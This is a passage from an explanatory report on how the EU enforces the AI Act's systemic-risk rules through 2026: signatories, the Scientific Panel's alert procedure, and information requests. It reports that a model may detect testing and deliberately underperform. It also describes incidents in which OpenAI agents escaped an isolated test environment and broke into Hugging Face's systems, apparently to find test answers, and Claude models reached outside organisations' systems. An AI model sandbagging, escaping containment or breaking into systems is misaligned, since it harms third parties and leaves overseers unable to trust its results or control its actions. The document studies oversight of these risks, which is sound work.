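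Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its refusal to sign the other chapters makes no difference for systemic risk, since the chapter it signed is the one that deals with it.

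Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. A year later, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) announced that the company was signing a different code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content rather than systemic risk. TechInformed noted that no company based in China was on the first list of signatories, and the major Chinese developers were still missing in September 2026.

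If Meta or a Chinese developer places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, the law gives it the same four duties as OpenAI. But it has not agreed to send a framework or a model report, and it has no two-day or five-day deadline for reporting incidents. The AI Office has to judge whether what the company offers instead is adequate, and cannot easily compare it with the signatories' reports. The Office may therefore know less about these companies than about the signatories, which were more willing to cooperate.

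### Complaints, whistleblowers and dialogues

Article 89 allows the AI Office to take the "necessary actions" to monitor providers. Since 31 July 2026, downstream providers have been able to send the Office complaints through a dedicated channel, in any of the EU's official languages. According to ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must describe the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting an infringement.

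These businesses are well placed to notice some problems. A company that has built a legal chatbot on someone else's model will know if the provider has withheld documentation that the Act requires, or if an update has made the model easier to misuse. But it usually cannot see the provider's internal tests or security, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on. The European Commission promises to treat complaints made through this channel confidentially, but it does not accept anonymous ones.

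Members of the public have no equivalent. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone but expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. A security researcher who finds that a model will help design a virus would have to report it another way, perhaps by writing informally to the AI Office or persuading a member of the Scientific Panel to raise it.

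People who work for or with a provider can report possible violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as secure. The experts behind the safety chapter had asked for such a channel in July 2025 because they considered existing legal protections too limited. For example, a researcher could tell the Office that managers had left a worrying test result out of the model report, which almost nobody outside the company could know. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but an employee in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on it against an American employer.

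The AI Office has also learned a good deal from its informal compliance dialogues with providers. Officials can raise a question before a release, when a company can still change its plans easily, and engineers may speak more freely than they would in a formal procedure. Signatories also discuss how to apply the Code consistently in a taskforce that the Office chairs. But outsiders cannot tell how hard the Office presses companies or what a company has agreed to change.

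### How far the AI Office can check what providers declare

The AI Office depends on providers' own statements at nearly every stage. The provider calculates how much computation it used, chooses and runs the tests, and decides whether the risk is acceptable and which events count as serious incidents. A company that wanted to delay scrutiny could understate a risk at any of these points. Companies are also racing to release models before their competitors, so even honest managers have a reason to accept a favourable result without much questioning.

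In November 2026, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) took up this problem in an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on self-declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about their use of computation and their test results. They also ask for full enforcement of the Act, up to fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

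There are still good reasons to leave the first assessment to providers. They know what went into the training data and how the model behaved during training, and they hold the records of how customers use it. They can test versions without safeguards every few days, while an authority would need time to arrange access and learn to use the model well. Only providers can retrain the model. Requiring the AI Office to approve every test in advance would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and a company could later cite the approval when something went wrong.

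These are strong reasons for having providers do the tests, but they do not show that the AI Office should trust the results. Because a provider knows its model better than the Office does, a misleading report would be hard to detect. An honest report can also be wrong, since the Code warns that a model may detect that its developer is testing it and deliberately perform worse than it could. The developer would then report low risk in good faith.

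The Code provides for some checks by outsiders. Signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. If it used no independent evaluators before release, it must justify this in the model report. These checks are valuable, but the company sets the criteria for selecting the evaluators, and non-signatories have not agreed to them.

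More verification would require more staff. The experts who drafted the safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, which has over 40, and 200 for implementing the whole Act. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow frontier AI developments. That seems to have improved. At a meeting in November 2026, the Office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

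The Office would not need to repeat all of a provider's work. It could check a claim about computation fairly easily against records of how many chips the provider used and for how long. With access to the model, it could also rerun a few important tests itself. Omissions are much harder to find, because checking a sample of test results will not uncover a test the provider never ran or an incident it failed to recognise.

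Someone working inside the company might notice such omissions. Hungary has proposed involving external evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report on a 1 December 2026 meeting of EU ministers. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission station anyone permanently at a provider's offices, so the proposal would need either the companies' consent or a change in the law.

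## June 2026: the Scientific Panel and its power to raise an alert

The AI Act also gives outside experts a formal role in identifying systemic risks. The Scientific Panel's 60 members answer the AI Office's questions, but they can also send it a qualified alert about a particular model on their own initiative. After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's powers over the model's provider.

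*Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) creates the Panel and lists its tasks. Members also help develop tests for models, advise on which models pose systemic risk and support national authorities that ask for help. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which the European Commission adopted on 7 March 2025 with the member states' approval.

### How the Commission chose the members

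The Commission took applications to the Scientific Panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025. It required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in a field such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or measuring training computation. On 1 June 2026, it announced the members it had selected in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

National quotas limited that choice. The Implementing Regulation requires one to three nationals from each member state and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Commission may depart from this if a country has no suitable applicant or if the Panel would otherwise lack important expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must also make up at least four-fifths of the Panel.

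Kai Zenner objected to the quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), while the Commission was still choosing the panel's members. Zenner works for Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, but wrote in a personal capacity. He blamed the quotas on the member states, whose approval the Commission needed, and doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and choose the best of the hundreds of applicants.

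The Commission largely kept to the quotas. Its list includes nationals of all 27 member states, seven of which have the maximum of three. Iceland and Norway have one member each, which brings the total from these countries to 49, just above the minimum of 48. The other 11 members come from countries such as Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

The quotas probably did less harm than Zenner feared, because they apply to nationality, not place of work. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI* reports that only one of the three Italians, Walter Quattrociocchi, lives and works in Italy. The other two work at Oxford and Cambridge. For the same reason, the quotas do not stop one institution from being heavily represented. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are on the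 Panel, including the chair.

Two members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter. They know in detail what signatories have promised to do, which should help the Panel notice when a company fails to do so. They may be slower to notice a risk that the chapter overlooks.

The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair, after the Panel recommends candidates by simple majority. Both serve the same two-year term as the other members. The Panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. If the Commission dismisses a member, it normally takes the replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

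Members work for the Panel on top of their regular jobs. The Commission covers their travel but pays them only when they lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert without such a request is unpaid. This could discourage alerts, since a convincing case against a large company might take weeks to assemble.

### Independence and conflicts of interest

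Members may not be employees of any provider of AI systems or models during their term. They also may not have a contract with a provider that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close relatives, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies.

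The ban on contracts applies to the expert personally, so it does not clearly cover someone whose employer works for a provider. Marius Hobbhahn is the co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers. According to the Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to evaluate models before release. Apollo's results appear in the companies' published safety documents for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others.

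Through his work, Hobbhahn has seen how leading models behave before their public release, which few academics have. But his company depends on good relations with the laboratories that give it access. He might seem too close to OpenAI if the Panel considered an alert about an OpenAI model, and Meta could complain that he works with its competitors if the alert concerned a Meta model.

Zenner expected this difficulty. He wanted independent evaluators on the Panel but accepted that the best experts often have some connection with industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test a model. He considers these ties acceptable if enough other members have none and the Panel is impartial as a group.

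The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, takes a much stricter view. Article 68 requires the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts of interest, but ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that this will be impossible, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic research to influence regulators. It also warns that a provider could overturn a decision in court if the Panel was not objectively impartial, and cites a pharmaceuticals case where such a challenge succeeded.

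If everyone with an indirect tie were excluded, the Panel would lose many of the people who best understand the models. But the legal risk is still serious, because a provider facing a large fine would look for any weakness in how the case began. Keeping members with a clear interest in a particular case away from it would address much of that risk. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, but leaves who may vote on an alert to the Panel's own rules of procedure.

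A member can also be too close to the AI Office. Alessandro Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser, was still on the European Commission's list of Panel members in November 2026. Under Article 68, members may not take instructions from anyone when they carry out the Panel's tasks. Abate would be in an awkward position if he advised the Office on a model and then had to vote on an alert suggesting that the Office had missed something.

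The Office runs the Panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat identifies conflicts of interest and must agree to the Panel's rules of procedure. The Office may also dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence. These arrangements are practical, since part-time experts need administrative help, but they give the Office a good deal of influence over a body that may have to criticise it.

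Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

### The two grounds for an alert

Article 90(1) allows the Panel to send an alert if it "has reason to suspect" either of two things:

- A general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
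- A general-purpose AI model meets the conditions in Article 51, which decide whether a model counts as one with systemic risk.

The first ground for an alert is a danger from a particular model. The Panel could send an alert if its members found that a named model gives reliable instructions for a dangerous step in weapon-making that earlier models got wrong. A general warning that AI may soon help terrorists make weapons would not be enough. The Panel does not need proof, and it can send an alert before anyone has been harmed.

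The second ground concerns a model's legal classification. The Panel might suspect that a company trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and never notified the Commission, or find that a model below the threshold performs as well as the leading ones. Either could lead the Commission to designate the model. If the designation is based on equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission considers factors such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

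This ground partly addresses the weakness of a compute threshold, because sixty researchers who follow new models for their own work may notice a dangerous model that its developer saw no reason to report.

### How the Panel adopts an alert

Any member may start preparing an alert at any time, without permission from the chair or the Commission. The alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the Panel's reasons. It can also include other relevant information, such as results from the members' own tests.

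The Panel then votes. An alert needs "at least a simple majority of the members", or 31 of the current 60. Because the majority is of members, not of votes cast, not voting has the same effect as voting against. The Commission justifies the requirement by the consequences an alert could have for the provider. The requirement also protects the Panel's reputation, since a single member with a weak case cannot raise an alert in the Panel's name.

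Getting 31 busy people to read a technical document quickly could be difficult. The Panel's rules of procedure may allow a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. This would save time, but a provider might dispute a majority made up partly of people who never replied.

After the vote, the Panel sends the alert through a secure channel that the AI Office must provide. The Panel can later correct or withdraw the alert through the same channel.

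### The AI Office's two weeks

Under Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation, the AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to take any measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. These range from a request for information to the withdrawal of a model. If it decides against all of them, it must close the alert.

The Office must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure, but does not need its agreement. Once the Office has decided to act, the secretariat consults the Panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur (the person in charge of a task) and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. Experts can therefore stay involved in a case that began with an alert, even at steps where the Act does not provide for an adviser.

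The two weeks run from the day the Office receives the complete alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.

Suppose a company releases a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations. A Panel member finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks about as well as the leading models, and prepares an alert. The case might then go as follows:

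| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 December 2026 | The company releases the model in the Union. |
| Monday 14 December | The member finishes a draft alert and sends it to the rest of the Panel. |
| Friday 8 January 2027 | The Panel adopts the alert with 34 of 60 members in favour. |
| Monday 11 January | The AI Office receives the alert. If it is complete, the Office has until 25 January to decide. |
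| Wednesday 20 January | The Office asks for the records of the member's tests. |
| Wednesday 3 February | The Office receives the records, and the alert is now complete. The new deadline is 17 February. |
| Monday 15 February | The Office informs the AI Board. |
| Tuesday 16 February | The Office decides to launch a request for information to the company. |

The table assumes that a request for missing information restarts the two-week period. One could also argue that it only pauses it. The Office would then have had five days left on 3 February and would have needed to decide by 8 February. The wording supports a restart, because the period begins only when the alert is complete.

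In this example, 11 weeks pass between the release and a decision to ask the company questions. The Panel needs almost six of those weeks to prepare and adopt the alert. The Office then takes just over five weeks to make a decision that should take two. The Implementing Regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask for more information, so an Office that wanted to avoid a decision could keep the alert incomplete for some time. The Panel can make this harder by attaching its test records from the start.

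If a danger is urgent, the Commission can act while the Panel is still discussing its draft.

### Where the Panel gets its evidence

The Panel cannot order a provider to hand over documents or open up a model, so its members have to start by testing publicly available models, reading the safety documents that companies publish and using their colleagues' research. This works quite well for models whose weights anyone can download, but badly for unpublished safety tests and models that a company uses only internally.

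The Panel can also hold hearings. If at least three members ask for one, the chair may request that the secretariat organise it. A hearing on cyberattacks might include hospital security staff, companies that build products on the model and the provider itself. Nobody has to attend, but the Commission must publish the conclusions and the list of participants, so a company's absence would be public.

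The Panel can ask the Commission to request internal documents from the provider under Article 91(3). The rapporteur, who is the member leading the task, makes this request to the Commission, and at least a third of the Panel (20 of 60 members) must authorise it. This threshold is lower than the majority needed for an alert, which makes sense because members may need the documents to decide whether an alert is justified.

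The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information, and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, and the same rule about incomplete requests applies. It must consider the provider's trade secrets as well as the Panel's needs. If it agrees, it may prepare a request for the Commission to send. If it refuses, it must give the Panel its reasons. The Office also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions on them.

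This procedure has two drawbacks for alerts. First, only a rapporteur can use it, and the Commission chooses the rapporteurs in consultation with the chair. A member who starts work on an alert alone may therefore need the Commission's cooperation before requesting any documents.

The other drawback is that only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read what the provider sends. They get access for a limited time and must first explain how they will keep the material secure. If the case for an alert depends on these documents, the other 57 members must vote without reading them. Restricting access reduces the risk of leaks, but it requires a lot of trust from members whose votes could expose a company to an investigation.

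Some members may also have information they cannot share, because companies usually require outside testers to sign confidentiality agreements before they see an unreleased model. An evaluator on the Panel could have good reason to worry about a model but be unable to put the evidence in an alert. The Panel could try to obtain the same test results through the Commission, but someone would have to justify the request without revealing them.

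### The Panel's work up to November 2026

The Panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen on 9 October 2026. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor what advanced models are doing, and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems).

On 18 November, Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the Panel to the representatives of the member states, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Panel held its second regular meeting in Brussels on 23 November, the first that members could attend in person. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited them to suggest other subjects.

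The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the areas in which members discussed what to work on first:

- methods of evaluating models;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and "socio-technical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

These areas include all four systemic risks named in the Code of Practice, which should help members compare a company's safety claims with their own findings. The Panel was then almost six months old and still deciding the scope of its first work in these areas, so it had probably not examined many models in depth.

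By early December 2026, no public evidence showed that the Panel had issued a qualified alert, and the Commission's accounts of the two November meetings mention none. The Panel could still have issued one without the public knowing. The Commission must publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal business secrets or harm the Union's strategic interests, but this rule does not mention alerts by name. An alert about a dangerous capability would also probably contain details that nobody should publish.

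The members may have had concerns even though no alert is known. They contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, which ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November. A formal alert would have added little because the Office was already investigating, and suggesting questions was quicker than collecting 31 votes for a warning about incidents that Virkkunen had already discussed with the members.

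### Whether the AI Office could ignore an alert

An alert forces the AI Office to make a decision, but the Panel has no say in it. Even if all 60 members agreed that a model was dangerous, the Office could close the alert two weeks later. The Panel has no right of appeal under the Act. It could presumably send a new alert with better evidence, but the same officials would decide on it.

An alert also gives the Commission few new powers, so it is mainly useful when the Office has overlooked a problem or would prefer not to deal with it. For instance, officials might hesitate to investigate an American company during trade talks. A formal warning from the Panel would make it harder for them to delay.

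The Office would arguably find an alert hard to ignore. An alert sets out facts and reasons, and must have the support of a majority of a panel that the Commission selected. If the Office closed the alert and the model later helped criminals shut down a hospital, members of the European Parliament would want to know who had read the warning and what they did about it. A cautious official would probably at least send the provider a request for information, which takes little effort and is easy to defend.

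A request for information counts as a measure under Article 19, so the Office can respond to an alert by sending questions and leaving the model on the market while it waits for answers. This would be sensible if the evidence were uncertain, but it would mostly cause delay if the Panel had already shown that the model was dangerous.

The argument also depends on someone outside the Office knowing about the alert. The Office must inform the AI Board before it acts on an alert, but Article 19 does not require it to inform the Board or give reasons when it closes one. The same Implementing Regulation does require reasons when the Office refuses the Panel's request for information or a national authority's request for expert help. Panel members' duty of confidentiality may prevent them from complaining publicly. The Office could therefore close an alert without the member states or the public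 learning of it.

The Office could fill this gap fairly easily by sending the AI Board a short explanation whenever it closes an alert, leaving out any dangerous details or business secrets. National governments could then ask questions and use their right to give the Commission an opinion on the alert. The Panel could propose this in its rules of procedure, but would need the agreement of the secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run.

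## August 2026: the first requests for information

By 26 August 2026, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. These were its first formal steps against providers under the AI Act, and it did not need an alert from the Scientific Panel to take them.

### What the Commission may ask for

According to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require, such as its account of how it trained and tested the model. It can also ask for "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

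The second kind is probably more useful for systemic risk, because a company cannot avoid a question by keeping poor records. For example, the Commission could ask how many employees can copy a model's weights, even if no existing document contains the number. It can ask without suspecting a breach, as long as it needs the answer to check whether the company complies.

According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not specify how many days the provider must be given.

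The stated purpose lets the company, and later a court, judge whether a question is necessary. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely. A provider of an AI model could try the same argument.

Article 91(5) requires the provider or its representative to supply the requested information. A company must answer through the people whom the law or its own statutes authorise to represent it. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send and could still be fined if an outside law firm left out a test result. Providers based outside the Union must generally appoint an authorised representative inside it before they release a model there, so the Commission has a contact in the EU even when the developer is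 in California or China.

Before requesting information, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company, which could save both sides work. Officials might learn that the company keeps separate test records for each version of a model, and word their questions accordingly. The company also learns in advance what the officials want to know.

### Requests about AI systems

The AI Office can also demand information about the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot built on its developer's own model, but under different rules. For these systems, it can send a "simple" request, which the company may ignore, or issue a binding formal decision. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the member states wrote the exemption from answering simple requests into their negotiating text for the Omnibus. EU competition law has long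 had the same two options.

| | Request about a model (Article 91) | Simple request about a system | Decision about a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it be fined for a misleading answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company can therefore ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the reply must be accurate. It must reply to a request under Article 91, even though the Commission has not adopted a formal decision. According to Agence Europe, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that answering requests about models would become mandatory in August 2026.

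The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, blurred this distinction slightly when he explained why he would not name the companies. In the Italian version of his remarks in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, he calls the letters "semplici richieste di informazioni" (simple requests for information). He presumably meant that the Commission was only asking for information and was not accusing anyone. The companies still had to answer, because the letters concerned models.

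### When the requests went out, and to whom

The Commission had sent the first requests by the afternoon of 26 August, when Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported a spokesman's confirmation. Mondaq dates them to Saturday 29 August. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, and Mondaq's date probably comes from her post.

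Reports also disagree about how many companies received the questions. The Commission sent one set on safety and security and another on copyright. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the copyright set. So does Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays Virkkunen's interview with the news site Euractiv. Regnier, however, gave "more than 30" as the total for both sets.

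Virkkunen's figures support Regnier's version. In an interview reported on 9 October, she said about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Both numbers are approximate, and some companies may have received both sets, but "more than 30" is most likely the total.

The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. Borak reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. In the October interview, Virkkunen confirmed that the companies questioned included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

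### The two sets of questions

Nemko Digital lists the subjects of the safety questions, which went to developers of the most advanced models:

- how the company protects its models and the buildings and machines they run on, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- what access it gives to external evaluators;
- what it has done about the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

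These subjects follow the duties in Article 55 fairly closely. The AI Office may learn most from the question about recommendations, because a company can give outside testers generous access and then ignore what they find. The Office could quickly see whether this had happened from a list of the recommendations and the company's response to each.

The Commission sent the requests with guidance on how companies should have outsiders evaluate their models. Virkkunen explained that the models are now so advanced that testing them takes great expertise and enough time. Article 91 lets the Commission request information but does not oblige companies to follow the accompanying guidance. Still, officials will probably compare the companies' answers with it.

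According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The Commission asked them to provide the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Authors and publishers need the summaries to find out whether a company may have used their work.

The Star links the requests to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The subjects in Nemko Digital's list are general, and the Commission could have asked about all of them if neither incident had happened. The incidents made the safety questions more urgent, but the copyright questions had nothing to do with them.

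### What a request does not show

The Star describes the requests for information as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. Officials might send one because they suspect the company of something, because its model is among the most capable, or because they know little about it.

The AI Office may still have concerns about a provider that received no request. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Officials may have pressed one of these companies hard about a problem without sending it a formal letter.

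If Mondaq's account is right, the companies that received the copyright requests had not published a summary that the Act requires. A missing summary looks like a breach if the model was released after 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to publish one for older models.

### What the Commission has said about the replies

The Commission has said little publicly about the replies. Regnier told reporters only that the dialogue with all the companies was continuing. In October, Virkkunen described what the Commission had asked but not what it had learned. Outsiders therefore do not know which companies answered on time or whether officials found the answers complete.

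In mid-September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But he was responding to reports of further incidents, so the remark is weak evidence about the quality of the replies. The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents.

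It would be reasonable to keep most of the safety replies secret, because a precise description of how a laboratory guards its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. The Commission could safely publish more general information, such as how many companies answered by the deadline and how many received follow-up questions. The results of the copyright requests are easier to check because the training-data summaries have to be public. Anyone who knew which companies the Commission had written to could see whether each had published its summary.

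### Routine questions or questions on suspicion

Before the AI Office's power to request information took effect, Christoph asked whether the Office would use it routinely or only in exceptional cases. He argued that sending requests to every signatory of the Code would give the Office a baseline and reveal gaps before they became accepted practice. If the Office waited for a specific failure, he thought, companies would conclude that it acts only after something goes wrong.

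Christoph drew on the Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, within months of the duties for large platforms taking effect. None of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made other platforms take the law more seriously.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks, also wanted early action. She told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She thought the Commission should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. SaferAI was one of the organisations behind an open letter asking the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve".

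Routine requests also have a diplomatic advantage. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. If the Commission wrote only to companies it suspected, every letter to an American laboratory could look like an accusation. The same questions sent on the same day to American, Chinese and European developers are harder to portray that way. Officials can also compare the answers.

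The main argument against routine requests is that the AI Office's small safety unit would have to read the replies while also studying model reports, following up incidents and preparing evaluations. Ten companies could easily send thousands of pages. Formal questions can also make companies more guarded, because a false answer may lead to a fine and lawyers will want to check every sentence. Christoph himself warns that enforcement could produce paperwork with no useful safety information.

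These objections are much stronger for the whole industry than for the ten or so most advanced developers. Sending each of those developers the same short set of questions once or twice a year seems worth the work, particularly if the questions leave out what the companies already report under the Code. The Office can reasonably wait for a visible reason, such as a complaint or a missing summary, before questioning anyone else. The August round roughly matched this division. The Commission sent general safety questions to about ten leading developers and copyright questions to companies with an obvious gap.

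Only weeks before the requests, the Commission had called informal dialogue its "first tool of choice". The copyright requests are consistent with this, since they went to companies that had stayed out of the dialogues. The request to OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to explain that way, because Regnier said the Commission had been in contact with both very recently. Perhaps officials wanted the companies to put on the record, under threat of a fine, what they had already said informally.

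### Lighter treatment for signatories

The Commission says in its guidelines on general-purpose models that it will treat companies that have signed the Code of Practice differently from those that have not. According to Christoph, signatories can expect more trust from the Commission. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail.

A practical reason for this is that the AI Office already has signatories' frameworks and model reports, so it needs less information from them than from non-signatories. This difference also gives companies a reason to sign the Code. Christoph points out that Meta, the best-known company outside the Code, would have to choose between accepting it and facing heavier scrutiny.

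Critics can fairly reply that the Code is meant to be voluntary, so a company that complies by other adequate means should not face extra questions as punishment for refusing to sign. Under the EU principle of equal treatment, the Commission would need an objective reason to treat two similar providers differently. Missing information is such a reason, but it justifies only the questions needed to fill the gap. If Meta gave the Office documents as complete as a signatory's, there would be little reason to send it extra requests.

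The other objection is that a company's signature is little evidence that its safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the full Code before their models broke into other organisations' systems. The Office can reasonably avoid asking signatories whether a policy exists, because it has the policy on file. It has much less reason to trust them on whether staff follow the policy, or whether the policy would stop a capable model from escaping.

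The August requests suggest that the Commission sees this too. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the Code, as well as Chinese firms that had not. When Virkkunen explained why some developers had received no request, she cited their recent dialogue with the Commission and did not mention the Code. A company that wants to avoid formal questions may therefore gain more from answering informal ones well than from signing, although neither protected OpenAI or Anthropic.

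## October to December 2026: the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In November 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, about tests in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. By early December, it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The outcome is uncertain, partly because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

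### The July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models should have stayed in an isolated environment, but they reached the open internet and got into Hugging Face's live systems, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July and reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. More than 700 agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, took part. According to ECO, they ran on two OpenAI models.

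Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations. The tests should have run in a simulation, but a configuration error at Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic, had left them connected to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

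Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has also mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. Punto Informatico reports that the agents' targets included European, Australian and American websites.

### The Panel's special meeting and its questions

Virkkunen raised these incidents at the Scientific Panel's special meeting on 9 October. In her opening remarks, she told the members what the AI Office had already asked the leading developers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The Office had therefore asked about containment in general but still lacked a full account of the failures.

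After the meeting, the Panel contributed questions for new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission says the requests covered every case in which the companies' models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security.

Asking about all breaches can bring out cases that nobody outside the company knows of, and a company that leaves some out risks a fine for an incomplete answer. The best-known incidents were already public, so a question about Hugging Face alone might have produced little more than a copy of a published report.

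The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises. Developers often monitor an agent by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If that reasoning becomes shorter, harder to read or a less accurate guide to what the model then does, staff may notice an attack only after it has begun. The Panel had discussed this on 9 October, so the question may well have come from its members.

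The requests were still the AI Office's own. In its account, the Commission does not mention the Panel's formal procedure under Article 91(3). The informal route was quicker, but it gives the Panel no clear right to see the replies. That could waste some of the Panel's expertise, because it is probably harder to judge whether a company's explanation of an escape is plausible than to think of the question.

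### Two rounds of requests

Press reports date the requests to August, October or November. The evidence fits two rounds best:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | By 26 August 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
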